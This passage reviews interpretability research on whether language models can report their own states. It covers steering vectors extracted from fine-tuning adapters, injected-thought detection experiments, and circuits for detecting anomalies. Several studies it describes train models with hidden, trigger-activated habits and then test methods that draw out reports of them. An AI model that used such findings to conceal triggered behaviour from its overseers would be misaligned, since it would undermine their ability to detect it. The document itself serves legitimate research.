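where $s$ is a fixed scale. $A$ has $r$ rows and $B$ has $r$ columns, and $r$ is the rank of the adapter. The added term depends on $x$, so fine-tuning could in principle do something different for every input. But if $BAx$ is nearly the same for every $x$, the fine-tuned model is just the original model with a steering vector permanently switched on.

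In a rank-one adapter, $A$ is a single row and $B$ a single column, so $BAx$ is the vector $B$ multiplied by the number $A\cdot x$. Take $s=1$ and $B=(1,0,2)$, and let all inputs share a large first coordinate:

| Input | x | Added vector if A = (0.5, 0.1, −0.1) | Added vector if A = (0, 1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A choice between two lotteries | (4, 1, 0) | (2.1, 0, 4.2) | (1, 0, 2) |
| "Are you cautious or bold?" | (4, 0, 1) | (1.9, 0, 3.8) | (−1, 0, −2) |
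| A passage of naval history | (4, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 4) | (0, 0, 0) |

With the first $A$, the adapter adds roughly $(2,0,4)$ whatever the input. Suppose that a high first coordinate makes the model take the gamble, and that the third coordinate determines the logit of the word "bold" in the output. Training on lotteries rewards only the choice, but it also raises the logit of "bold" by about 4 when someone asks the model about itself. The second $A$ also makes the model more likely to gamble, but less likely to call itself bold.

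A rank-one adapter can only add multiples of $B$, so the added vectors in both columns lie along a single line. Only the first adapter acts as a steering vector, because its multiplier hardly changes.

### Extracting the vector

Wang and colleagues trained rank-64 adapters, which could have added vectors in many different directions, on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. For the risk task, a single adapter in layer 22 did as well as adapters in every layer. They recorded the vectors this adapter added at the last 20 tokens of a training example and at the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet. They then compared every pair of these 40 vectors using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Almost all of the 780 similarities were close to 1 in absolute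 value.

This result is striking for a rank-64 adapter, but it doesn't show that the added vector is constant. Cosine similarity ignores length, and dropping the sign hides reversals, so the second adapter in the table above would score as well as the first. The better test was to replace the adapter with one fixed vector. Wang and colleagues computed this vector either by taking the first principal component of the recorded vectors (roughly, the main direction they share) or by scaling them all to length one and averaging. They set its length to match what the adapter added on average.

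They reported the comparison in most detail for a task in which the model sees inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless codename, then has to describe the function, for example $3x+2$, in words or code. The extracted vectors matched the adapter in early layers, but they gave more variable results and generalised less well. Vectors trained from scratch on the same data did better, equalling or beating the adapters on the risk task, on the functions, and on a task in which the model learns distances to "City 12345" and has to identify the city. For functions and cities, the experimenters added the vector only at the codename, so it was constant for a given name but was not applied to all text.

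Wang and colleagues suggest that the original model already represents concepts such as risk, and that fine-tuning finds a vector pointing to the right one. The logit lens supports this for risk. It linked a vector from a model trained to play safe to words for "reduce", "lowering" and "cautious" in several languages, though also to the unrelated word "clarinet". For the other tasks, the logit lens gave nothing readable. In the function tasks, retraining with a different random seed produced a vector with little similarity to the first. Quite different directions can therefore have the same effect in those tasks, which fits less well with the idea of one ready-made representation.

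Bozoukov and colleagues reduced the adapter to rank one in a single layer and then replaced it with a vector. The table shows the share of answers they graded as self-aware.

| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| LoRA, rank 1, one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from LoRA | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
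| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

Scores drop very little at each step, except in the word game, where the small adapter scores somewhat lower than the large one. The paper gives no scores for the models before fine-tuning, but vectors from the wrong domain provide a rough baseline. A vector for risky choices led to self-aware answers about code in 18–22% of cases, and a vector for insecure code led to self-aware answers about risk in 10–11%.

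The vectors for the two domains were also nearly perpendicular. The risk vectors still scored 0.92 or above after their components along the code vectors were removed. Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that models may be adopting "context-specific" self-aware personas and have no unified self-awareness. Their data rule out a large shared component in the vectors that fine-tuning adds, but a general mechanism for answering questions about oneself could still exist in the original weights and respond to either vector.

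Many of the test questions ask for a single word, which a vector can easily produce. If the vector promotes "risk" wherever a word about risk would fit, the model will answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety. Answers to questions that ask for a number between 0 and 100 are harder to explain this way.

### Habits that depend on a trigger

A constant vector can produce even a behavior that appears only under certain conditions. Wang and colleagues trained Gemma to take risks when the prompt contained a trigger and to avoid them otherwise. A single vector, added at the last token whether or not the trigger was present, produced the right choice on nearly all new examples.

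Attention offers an explanation. Adding $v$ to the activation at the last token changes that token's query, so its match with the key at an earlier position $s$ becomes

$$(W_Q(h+v))\cdot k_s = (W_Q h)\cdot k_s + (W_Q v)\cdot k_s$$

If $W_Q v$ lines up with the trigger's key, the head copies information from the trigger whenever it is present. Wang and colleagues first checked this by using activation patching to restore the original queries at the last token in all layers, and the trigger stopped working.

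When asked about the trigger, however, the fine-tuned models did worse than both the original model and the models of Betley and colleagues, whether they used the adapter or the vector. A vector can therefore produce a habit almost perfectly without producing an accurate description of it. Because the self-reports failed with the adapter too, the result leaves open whether one vector would be enough for a correct report of a trigger.

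### Using the traces to obtain reports

Fine-tuning often leaves a trace in a model's activations that is present whatever the input, at least after narrow training. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They ran the original and fine-tuned versions on 10,000 texts unrelated to the fine-tuning data and averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. Adding this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text resembling its fine-tuning data. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the difference favoured words such as "stocks", "investments" and "high".

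Minder and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from overfitting. When all the training examples share one concept, a push towards that concept helps with all of them, so nothing in the training teaches the model when to apply it. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the bias. The single-vector account may therefore describe these narrow experiments better than it describes the training of commercial models, which covers many subjects.

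Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, used the traces to obtain reports from models that usually gave none. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to have hidden habits, such as answering in French whenever a rare marker appears in the prompt. They found a vector for each habit by subtracting the model's average activation on neutral prompts from its average on the fine-tuning data. They then trained a second LoRA adapter on general questions about the model's behaviour, rewarding activations that pointed towards the habit's vector and penalising departures from coherent English.

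With this adapter, the model described the habit correctly in at least one of five answers for 66% of prompts, averaged over seven habits and a control. An earlier method, which trains one adapter on many models and applies it to new ones, reached 39%. Correct reports with the new adapter also came mostly after the model had learned the habit. For the French habit, reports were correct on at most 8% of prompts early in fine-tuning and on more than half once the trigger worked reliably.

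When Kutsyk and Zieliński simply added the vector, their best steering setup gave a correct report in English on 8% of prompts, compared with 89% for the adapter. Strong steering made the model answer in French. So the same vector can lead a model to perform a habit or to describe it, depending on what else happens in the network. The vector's direction was essential, since training towards a rotated vector of the same length gave no correct reports.

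Kutsyk and Zieliński computed the vector from the training data and trained the model to use it, so their results don't show that a model can find the vector unaided. The model also often reported the right habit with a made-up condition, for example that it switches to French when the user greets it in Spanish. That would make sense if the vector contains the habit but not the condition that triggers it.

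### Reports that change from question to question

A constant vector suits a self-description like "I take risks", which is the same on every occasion. It is less clear how it could help a model predict its own answer to a particular question. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), Guo, Ruis and colleagues studied such predictions. They gave their main model, Qwen3-8B, multiple-choice questions that contained a hint such as "Hint: A" and asked how its answer would change without the hint.

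The training labels described the model's behaviour before training. A penalty discouraged the model from changing its ordinary answers, but they changed somewhat anyway. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanations fitted the new behaviour in 79% of cases, even though training had only rewarded explanations that fitted the old. Guo and colleagues also trained a fresh copy of the original model to explain the new behaviour. The copy did worse than the first model did at explaining itself, so the new behaviour wasn't simply easier to explain.

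Most of these runs trained all of the model's weights. LoRA adapters of rank 32, 64 and 80 gave no advantage to the model's current behaviour. The advantage appeared at rank 96 and grew with rank up to 256, the highest tested. Behaviour changed at every rank, so unchanged behaviour doesn't explain why the smaller adapters gave no advantage.

This result may still be compatible with an account in which rank one is enough, because rank only limits how many directions an adapter can use. Wang and colleagues' rank-64 adapters used little more than one direction, and Guo and colleagues don't report how many theirs used. A higher learning rate also increased the advantage when Guo and colleagues trained all the weights, so rank isn't the only setting that matters. The sweep shows that, with one training recipe and on one task, a model needed more capacity to track its own changed behaviour than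 to describe a single habit.

Results on nonsense questions are harder to explain with a single vector. Guo and colleagues trained the model to give arbitrary answers to questions full of invented words, but trained it to give explanations only for ordinary questions. It then explained its behaviour on the nonsense questions correctly 90.5% of the time, and a correct explanation depended on what it would have answered without the hint. One vector for a general tendency cannot encode a separate answer to each question. Presumably the model works out its answer in the usual way and uses the result in the explanation.

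### A common cause, or a report that reads the cause

The single-vector experiments show that adding one vector can be enough to produce both a habit and the model's description of it. They do not show how the description is produced. The vector might affect the habit and the description separately, or the model might produce the description through whatever disposes it to act that way.

In the toy example, the added vector influences gambling and self-description separately. If an experimenter erased the first coordinate after the adapter, the model would stop gambling but still call itself bold. Its self-description is therefore accurate only through causal bypassing, at least if "being bold" means being disposed to gamble. Someone who thinks boldness is the added vector could reply that the description does depend on the state it reports. The disagreement is thus partly about which state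 the model is supposed to be describing.

If the vector influences the choice and the description separately, the description should suffer when the habit is to avoid certain words, because it needs the very words that training has suppressed. A vector that promotes the idea of risk doesn't have this problem, since the choice and the description both call for that idea. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, tested a case of avoidance by training Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA to leave garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar out of its recipes. The share of dishes without any of the five rose from 4% to about 90%. But when the model had to list ingredients that it would avoid and a traditional chef would use, it named fewer of the five than before training. The average fell from 0.48 to 0.16 after training on corrected recipes, and to 0.07 after training with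 a reward for leaving the ingredients out.

The model also became much less likely to say that a professional chef would use any of these ingredients. Agarwal concludes that the reward taught the model to suppress the words regardless of whom the question was about. But when asked which ingredients it would use, the model predicted the contents of its own recipes with 87.8% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for a guess based on how often it avoids each ingredient. It could describe its habit as long as it didn't have to name the ingredients it left out. Agarwal did not test whether the adapter acted as a constant vector, but these results are what we would expect if it generally suppressed five words.

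To look for a closer connection between behaviour and report, Guo and colleagues patched activations at many layers and tokens of the question, and measured how far each patch moved the model's answer and its explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89 in the trained model, 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty on changed answers, and 0.20 in the original model. So training can make explanations depend on the same activations as answers, but the two could still have a common cause, because the patched activations come before both. The researchers also compared the effects on the explanation with the effects on the answer the model gives *without* the hint, which the model has to predict in its explanation. These effects correlated for patches in one direction but not in the other.

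Another way to examine the connection is to ask a model about other systems. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models how often they would behave in certain ways, such as giving up a correct answer under pressure, and showed them the exact test questions. The predictions correlated with the models' measured behaviour at 0.24. Answers to the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" correlated with it at 0.28, so asking about the model itself did not make the predictions more accurate. These models had not been trained to have a particular habit, but the same comparison would work on one that had learned to gamble. A vector that merely promotes the idea of risk should make such a model describe other AI systems as risk-seeking too.

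## The view that models sense only that something is unusual

In vgel's tests of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, injection shifted the model's answers to the detection question towards "yes" by more than a general bias towards "yes" can explain. Something in the model must therefore respond to the altered activation, but it may respond only to the activation being unusual, whatever the cause. The model would then report an injected thought because the user has just told it that there might be one.

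In its simplest form, such a detector measures how far an activation $h$ lies from the activation $\mu$ that would be normal at that point in the text, and favours "yes" above a threshold $\tau$:

$$s(h) = \lVert h-\mu \rVert, \qquad \text{yes if } s(h) > \tau$$

In the toy model with three numbers per activation, the normal activation was $(0,2,1)$, and injecting bread at strength 2 changed it to $(6,0,1)$. The difference is $(6,-2,0)$, whose length is 6.3. Suppose instead that nobody injects anything, but the user urges the model to talk about vinegar, which moves the activation to $(2,8,1)$. The difference is $(2,6,0)$, whose length is also 6.3. With a threshold of 5, the model reports an injected thought both times. Its score is only the length, so it can't use the score to identify the concept or to determine whether the concept came from the prompt.

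This view predicts that models should mistake other irregularities for injections, and that they should be poor at naming the injected concept except where the steering itself supplies the word. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) tested the first prediction, and Lederman and Mahowald tested the second. Both teams think that models respond to irregularity, but they disagree about what to call it. Lederman and Mahowald regard detecting an irregularity without identifying its content as a real form of introspection. Singh and colleagues reserve the strong sense of "introspection" for models that represent their own states as states, and they find no good evidence that models do this.

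### Thoughts that come from the prompt

Lindsey's experiment had only normal trials and injected ones, so a model that noticed only that its state was unusual would have scored as well as one that noticed an injection. Singh and colleagues added a third condition, which they call "gaslight". In this condition, they put a long passage before the usual instructions but don't alter the activations. The passage tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept such as sushi, that sushi is the answer to everything, and that it must bring up sushi in every response.

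The team tested five open models on 32 concepts. They injected each concept over the final line of the prompt, "Trial 1: What do you detect?", and searched for the layer and strength at which each model best detected injections. For Gemma they also steered the answer, because steering the prompt alone had no effect. They collected 500 answers per concept in the gaslight condition. For injections they collected 500 answers in total at each combination of layer and strength, then another 250 per concept at the best one. They gave the model two possible answers in some runs and three in others.

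| Model | Options: injection, nothing | Options: injection, prompt manipulation, nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Reproduces Lindsey's pattern, but also calls gaslight trials injections | Near chance, with a preference for "injection" |
| Qwen-3-32B | Same as Llama-3.1-70B | Strong preference for "nothing" |
| Gemma-3-27B | Largely reproduces Lindsey's pattern | Fails |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Similar to Llama-3.1-70B, but less clear | Guesses on both kinds of manipulation |
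| Qwen-2.5-72B | Almost never reports an injection | Fails |

Changing the wording of the three-option prompt led Llama-70B to attribute injections to the prompt about as often as it identified them correctly. But no model passed the test with any wording.

Singh and colleagues conclude that success with two options can't count as evidence of introspective access, since a general sensitivity to irregularity would also produce that success. They do not conclude that the models lack such access, and they think developers could probably train a model to tell the two manipulations apart.

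The irregularity view predicts the two-option result but fits the three-option result less well. A model that always noticed when something was unusual but had no idea why would be right on every control trial and half of the others, or two thirds overall. Guessing, or giving the same answer every time, would be right one third of the time. Llama-70B was near chance, and Qwen-3-32B mostly stopped reporting anything, although it had detected injections when it had two options. With a third option, these models confused the two causes and also lost much of their ability to tell an unusual trial from a normal one. Singh and colleagues allow for this, noting that some models may prefer one answer whatever happens.

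### Whether a model with access would know the source

The three-option failure is also hard to read as a lack of access, because recognising a gaslight trial doesn't require access to the model's activations. The passage about sushi is in the prompt, where any reader could point to it. A model that calls such a trial an injection has overlooked that passage or misunderstood what the options mean. With only two options, "injection" is an understandable answer, because a user who claims to be able to put thoughts into the model's mind has just tried hard to make it think about sushi.

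A model might also have access to its states but not to information about where they came from. People notice that a song is running through their heads without remembering where they heard it. Singh and colleagues accept in a footnote that a genuine monitor could represent the content of its states but not their origin. They also concede that some text would probably produce much the same activations as an injection does, in which case inspecting the activations could not distinguish the two. But they dispute the claim, implied by the phrase "steering awareness", that the reports track *interventions*.

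Their search may have made the two manipulations unusually alike. Llama-70B did best with an injection at layer 2 of 80, where adding a concept is rather like writing its name over every word of the question. Lindsey's best results came from injections about two thirds of the way through the model, which may create an activation that no ordinary text produces.

An experiment by Lederman and Mahowald counts against the idea that any irregularity is enough to cause a false report. In the usual prompt, the model's first reply to the experimenter is "Ok." They replaced it with a single concept word, such as "Blood.", and injected nothing. Neither Qwen3-235B nor Llama 3.1 405B ever claimed to detect an injected thought. However, one stray word is a much weaker influence than a page of orders to be obsessed, and these models are larger than the ones that failed Singh's test.

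### Labels taken from ordinary activations

A model that could detect only that its activations were unusual would have no information about them when they were normal. Evidence that models can read their normal activations would therefore show that they can detect more than irregularity. Two earlier papers seemed to provide such evidence, and Singh and colleagues re-examined both.

In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (2025), Ji-An and colleagues gave models short first-person descriptions of actions, such as telling a crying baby that one loves or hates her. They chose a direction in the model's activation space and sorted the sentences into two groups by how far each sentence's activation pointed along it. After seeing a series of sentences labelled by group, the model labelled new ones with above-chance accuracy, which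 Ji-An and colleagues took as a sign that it could monitor its activations.

This inference requires privileged access, meaning that the model uses facts about itself that an observer who sees only the text lacks. Singh and colleagues try to define this requirement with mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The text $t$ should reveal little about the label $y$, while the activation $h(t)$ should reveal a lot. No label could literally meet this condition. With fixed weights, the text determines the activation and the activation determines the label, so both reveal the label completely. The condition makes sense only as a claim about what an observer can work out from the text in practice.

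In practice, an observer can work out a good deal. Ji-An's team found some of their directions by training a classifier to separate ethical from unethical actions, so a model could predict the labels by judging the actions. Singh's team shuffled the ethical labels before training the classifier. The resulting direction was arbitrary. It was still a property of the model's activations, but it no longer matched anything in the meaning of the sentences. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always choosing the more common label, and Llama-3.1-70B and a Qwen model did similarly badly.

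Other directions were principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. For these, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the average of the sentence's token vectors before the model's first layer processed them. These classifiers did as well as the models or better.

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, used labels that seem harder to guess. They asked factual questions, such as what the capital of France is, and supplied false evidence for a wrong answer, such as Rome. They measured how strongly the model's layers represented each answer, sorted the results into three levels, and had the model predict the level from labelled examples. Singh's classifiers received only the initial vectors for two names, either the subject and the false answer (France and Rome)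 or the two answers (Paris and Rome), without the question or the false evidence.

| Level to predict (chance 33%) | Model's own prediction | Classifier: subject and false answer | Classifier: both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, true answer | 47% | 49% | 50% |
| Llama-70B, false answer | 39% | 51% | 54% |
| Gemma-27B, true answer | 45% | 53% | 52% |
| Gemma-27B, false answer | 41% | 50% | 48% |

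Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers respond to something as simple as how common a name is, since models recall facts about common names more reliably. Steinmetz Yalon's team had also injected a vector for the false answer, which changed the model's predictions in the expected direction. But the predictions would also change this way if the model based them on the names and the injection altered how it processed those names.

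The comparison isn't quite even, because the model had 30 labelled examples and the classifiers trained on up to 450. Equal accuracy also doesn't show that the model and the classifier use the same information. But the classifiers do show that a model could have reached these scores without reading its own activations, so the scores give no reason to think that it did. The results with shuffled labels are slightly stronger evidence, because models failed to read directions that have no meaning in the text. It remains unclear whether models can read the meaningful directions, because they could work out those labels from the text alone.

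### Noticing without naming

Lederman and Mahowald added 771 nouns to Lindsey's 50 concepts. Their main experiment covered every combination of layer and strength, for a total of 61,575 injection trials on Qwen3-235B and 26,272 on Llama 3.1 405B. Both models often reported an injected thought on these trials, but never on control trials.

When Qwen named the wrong concept, it named "apple" 75% of the time (3,542 of 4,733 wrong answers). "Apple" was also Llama's most frequent wrong answer, at 21%, and "dog" was common in both models. Lederman and Mahowald propose that the model detects something it cannot identify and defaults to a typical noun. When asked to name a word without any injection, Qwen produces "apple" with a probability of 97%.

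Lederman and Mahowald's own checks complicate this account a little, because they suggest that injection itself may make "apple" more likely. Without injection, Qwen gives "apple" a probability below 0.01% when asked what word it is thinking of, which is closer to the detection question than a request to name a word. Llama gives it a probability of about 0.01% even when asked to name a word. In another control, they injected ten words such as "statement" and "editor" and asked Qwen whether it had a special interest in fruits. It said yes in 23% of trials, but said no without injection. They leave the cause of these results for later work.

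The wrong guesses other than "apple" also tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected words. Lederman and Mahowald argue that if the detecting mechanism were sensitive to content, wrong guesses would resemble the injected concept. But their grading could hardly have shown this, because it counted near misses as correct. The grader, Claude 3 Haiku, was instructed to accept any guess in the same semantic neighbourhood, such as "cold" for "snow", and to mark a guess as wrong only if it was clearly unrelated. The leniency does strengthen the finding that correct names were rare. Even at one layer where Qwen was relatively good at naming, it got only about 10% right.

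Timing provides better evidence that naming is a separate process. In trials with early injections, "apple" and other wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the answer. Correct names appeared later, from about 15 words in for injections at the earliest of the four layers to about 43 at the latest. Qwen named the concept correctly in every repetition for only 9 of 6,568 combinations of concept, layer and strength. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped steering at the end of the prompt, detection hardly changed, but correct naming fell sharply, especially for injections at middle and late layers. This supports Sridharan's view that correct names come from steering that continues during the answer.

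Detection does depend partly on content, though. A detector that measured only distance would respond equally to all vectors of the same length. Singh and colleagues scaled their vectors to the same length for every model except Gemma, and still found that detection rates varied considerably between concepts. Kulveit's team found that random noise as long as a concept vector had almost no effect on a Qwen model's answers, even though noise is about as unusual as a concept. If these models have an irregularity detector, it must be much more sensitive to some directions than to others.

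### Surprise at the prompt

The irregularity that a model detects may be in the text it reads rather than in its activations. A model steered towards "bread" predicts text about bread, so a researcher's message and its own reply of "Ok." may seem strange to it. The model could then infer that someone has tampered with it. Lederman and Mahowald call this *probability matching*, and compare it to someone who concludes that they must be drunk because the room is spinning.

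The idea has a simple mathematical basis. A model's surprise at a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. Let $p_0$ be the model's predictions without steering and $p_\alpha$ its predictions with it. On text that follows $p_0$, steering changes the average surprise by

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_0}\bigl[\log p_0(x)-\log p_\alpha(x)\bigr] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0\,\Vert\,p_\alpha)\ \ge\ 0$$

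The quantity on the right, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two sets of predictions are identical and positive otherwise. Steering towards any concept therefore makes ordinary text more surprising to the model on average. A model that relied on this surprise would detect injections of every kind but have little information about which concept was injected.

To find out how much of the effect this explains, Lederman and Mahowald showed the model a transcript of the experiment with another model and asked whether that other model had received an injected thought. They steered only the model reading the transcript. If it relied on how strange the conversation seemed, it should have reported an injection as often for itself as for the other model. In the first version of their paper, *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, they found that the rates were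 roughly equal for injections at late layers. At early layers, Qwen reported injections in itself far more often, with a gap of up to 51 percentage points for injections about a quarter of the way through the network. Llama's largest gap was only 15 points. Lederman and Mahowald concluded that models use both inference from the prompt and direct access to their internals.

They later lost confidence in the second half of this conclusion. The question about another model came in a much longer prompt, so they wrote equally long versions in which the transcript was of a conversation with the model itself. Reports at early layers were then about as rare as they had been for the other model, so the gap had come largely from prompt length. They also tried a short prompt in which Qwen had to detect thoughts injected into a second participant called "Chat". Reports about Chat were far more common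 than reports about the other model had been in the long prompt, but often still much less common than Qwen's reports about itself. Some first-person advantage seems to remain, but how much probability matching explains depends heavily on how the experimenter asks. Reports about another model may also reflect the bias tied to the prompt rather than surprise.

In the trials where "Blood." replaced "Ok.", steering towards blood makes the reply less surprising, so a model relying on surprise should report fewer injections. This happened when Qwen judged another model that had answered "Blood." It reported an injected thought in 58% of trials without steering, and in as few as 34% with steering. But when Qwen judged itself, the reply made it report injections more often. Surprise at the prompt can't easily account for both results.

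Having the word in the conversation helped the models name the concept more than it helped them detect it. At best, naming rose from 10.5% to 30.9% for Qwen and from 4.5% to 17.1% for Llama. Lederman and Mahowald read this as further evidence that the two abilities are separate, but the evidence is rather weak, because a model that suspects an injection and sees an unexplained "Blood." in the conversation could easily guess the concept.

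Lederman and Mahowald see a precedent in psychology for a mechanism that detects an anomaly but guesses its content. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people often make up plausible accounts of their own mental processes, and Lederman and Mahowald think human introspection may likewise combine real detection with invented content. Singh and colleagues cite the same work as a reason for caution. They see little conflict between the two papers' findings, since one separates detection from naming and the other examines what detection consists of.

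### Telling one disturbance from another

If a model had only a single score for how unusual its state is, it could not distinguish two internal disturbances of equal size. In *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations* (2026), Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues tested whether models could make a similar distinction. While the model read a chosen sentence, they either set a random fraction $p$ of the numbers in its activations to zero, which is called dropout when done in training, or added random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number. They then asked the model multiple-choice questions, such as which of the two disturbances had occurred.

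Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could easily detect the disturbances, dropout and noise, and tell which sentence had received them, often without error. They could also describe the difference between the two "to a certain degree". This comparison is better than Singh's in one respect, because both disturbances are internal and the text is the same, so a model can't find the answer by reading it.

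A model's ability to tell dropout from noise is weaker evidence against a single score if one disturbance is much larger than the other, because the model could then tell them apart by size alone. Dropout removes an average of $p\lVert h\rVert^2$ from the squared length of an activation $h$. Noise adds a vector whose squared length averages $d\sigma^2$, where $d$ is the number of entries in the activation. The two disturbances are equally large when $\sigma^2 = p\lVert h\rVert^2/d$.

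The effects of the strongest settings differed. Fornasiere and colleagues asked eight models whether a disturbance had occurred. When there was none, no model said yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths, most models said yes at least 66% of the time for dropout and at least 95.9% for noise, though Llama3.1-8B, Olmo3.1-32B and Gemma4-31B did less well. Contraction can't explain a rise to 95.9%. A general push towards "yes" could explain it, but would not help a model choose between dropout and noise.

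A model that can make this choice has more information than the simplest irregularity view allows. But making the choice is not enough to meet the strong standard of Singh and colleagues, who point out that a model could learn to recognise the signature of a particular disturbance without representing it as something that happened to its own states.

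## The view that a nonlinear circuit detects the injection

If a model can sense that its activations are unusual, some arrangement of attention heads and MLP layers must do the sensing. Lindsey speculated about the simplest arrangement that might work, a single MLP layer with one neuron for each direction in which it measures unusual activity. If $\mu$ is the normal activation, neuron $i$ computes

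$$n_i(h) = \max\bigl(0,\; w_i\cdot(h-\mu)-\theta_i\bigr)$$

where $w_i$ is its direction and $\theta_i$ its threshold, and later layers turn any output above zero into a "yes". Such a layer would detect some concepts better than others, as Opus 4.1 does, because it would have neurons for only some directions. But $\mu$ is built into the neuron's weights, while the activation that counts as normal changes with every prompt. Lindsey inferred that the real mechanism must be somewhat more sophisticated.

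In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (March 2026), Uzay Macar, Li Yang and colleagues looked for the mechanism in an open model. Lindsey advised the project, so it is not an independent check on the conjecture. Macar and colleagues argue that detection happens in two stages. Very many components respond weakly to injected vectors, and together they switch off a small number of others that would otherwise push the answer towards "no".

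### Which concepts Gemma detects

Macar and colleagues did most of their experiments on Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 62 layers. They made steering vectors for Lindsey's 50 words and 450 others, injected them at layer 37 with strength 4, and asked the detection question 100 times for each concept. GPT-4.1-mini graded the answers. Gemma reported an injection on 38.2% of these trials and on none of the control trials.

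Gemma's detection rate varied widely by concept. It detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 others. It detected garlic 100% of the time and trees 97%, but never silk, mirrors or irony. Gemma generally did best with vivid, concrete things, whereas Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns, so findings about which concepts are easiest to detect may not carry over from one model to another.

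The absence of false positives also does not hold for every version of the prompt. Each question begins with a trial number, and the team's figure covers only numbers from 1 to 10. Some higher numbers led to false reports, and "Trial 30" reliably made Gemma claim to detect apples. A trivial change to the text can evidently have the same effect on the answer as an injection.

For the analysis that follows, the team split the concepts at a detection rate of 32%, which gave 242 detected and 258 undetected concepts. Gemma still reported most of the "undetected" concepts occasionally.

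### The case against a single "yes" direction

A simple explanation of the spread is that some concept vectors happen to point in a direction that favours "yes". Macar and colleagues took the difference between the average detected vector and the average undetected one, scaled it to length one, and called it $d$. Any concept vector can then be split into a part along $d$ and a remainder $r$:

$$v = (v\cdot d)\,d + r$$

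They exchanged one part or the other between detected and undetected concepts and measured detection again.

| | Unchanged | Part along d swapped | Remainder swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected concepts | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Undetected concepts | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

Swapping the part along $d$ and swapping the remainder each closed a little under half of the gap between 66.1% and 8.8%. If detection depended on $d$ alone, the first swap would have roughly exchanged the two rates and the second would have changed nothing. The team repeated the experiment with the direction that best predicted detection rates in a linear regression. This time the remainder mattered more than the direction. Swapping the remainder lowered the detection rate for detected concepts from 65.3% to 31.6%, while swapping the part along the direction lowered it only to 49.6%.

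These swaps are weaker evidence than they look, because they test only two directions. Suppose that detection really does depend on one direction, $w$, which is not quite the same as $d$. Then

$$w\cdot v = (v\cdot d)(w\cdot d) + w\cdot r$$

and swapping either part changes the result. A mechanism with a single direction would also produce a mixed table if the experimenters had picked a slightly wrong one.

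Injecting opposite vectors avoids this problem, because the argument covers every possible direction at once. The yes–no logit difference without injection, $L_0$, is negative because the model normally answers "no". If an injected vector $v$ simply adds $w\cdot v$, then

$$L(v)+L(-v) = (L_0+w\cdot v)+(L_0-w\cdot v) = 2L_0 < 0$$

The two values cannot both be positive, because $-v$ subtracts from the yes–no difference whatever $v$ adds to it. If one of them makes "yes" more likely, the other makes it less likely. The rescaling before the output step doesn't change the signs, because it divides by a positive number.

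Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts A and B and injected both A−B and B−A. Both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of detected concepts, compared with 3.2% of 1,000 pairs of undetected ones. Lindsey had similarly found that, at a suitable strength, Opus 4.1 noticed the negatives of concept vectors about as well as the originals. The words Opus then named, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no apparent pattern.

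Gemma seems to detect deviations along several directions, with either sign. Macar's team removed $d$ from the detected vectors and extracted the three main directions that remained. Each of them triggered detection when injected with either sign. One ran roughly from casual to formal language, another from concrete to abstract words, and the third from emotions to careers. This is evidence against a detector that uses only one direction and responds to large positive or negative values along it.

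### Whether contraction escapes the argument

Contraction, which shrinks the yes–no difference towards zero, does escape the argument about opposite vectors. If the shrinkage depends only on the length of the injected vector, $v$ and $-v$ raise the probability of "yes" equally. Contraction alone can never take that probability above one half, so it cannot account for the 55 concepts that Gemma detected at least 90% of the time. A mixture of contraction and a linear push could:

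$$L(\pm v) = \kappa L_0 \pm c$$

With $L_0=-6$, $\kappa=0.1$ and $c=1$, the probability of "yes" is 60% for one vector and 17% for its opposite, up from 0.2% without injection. The two values of $L$ still add up to a negative number, so the two probabilities must add up to less than 100%. Pairs whose probabilities added up to more than 100% would rule the mixture out. The share of pairs in which both directions triggered detection doesn't show how many pairs exceeded 100%.

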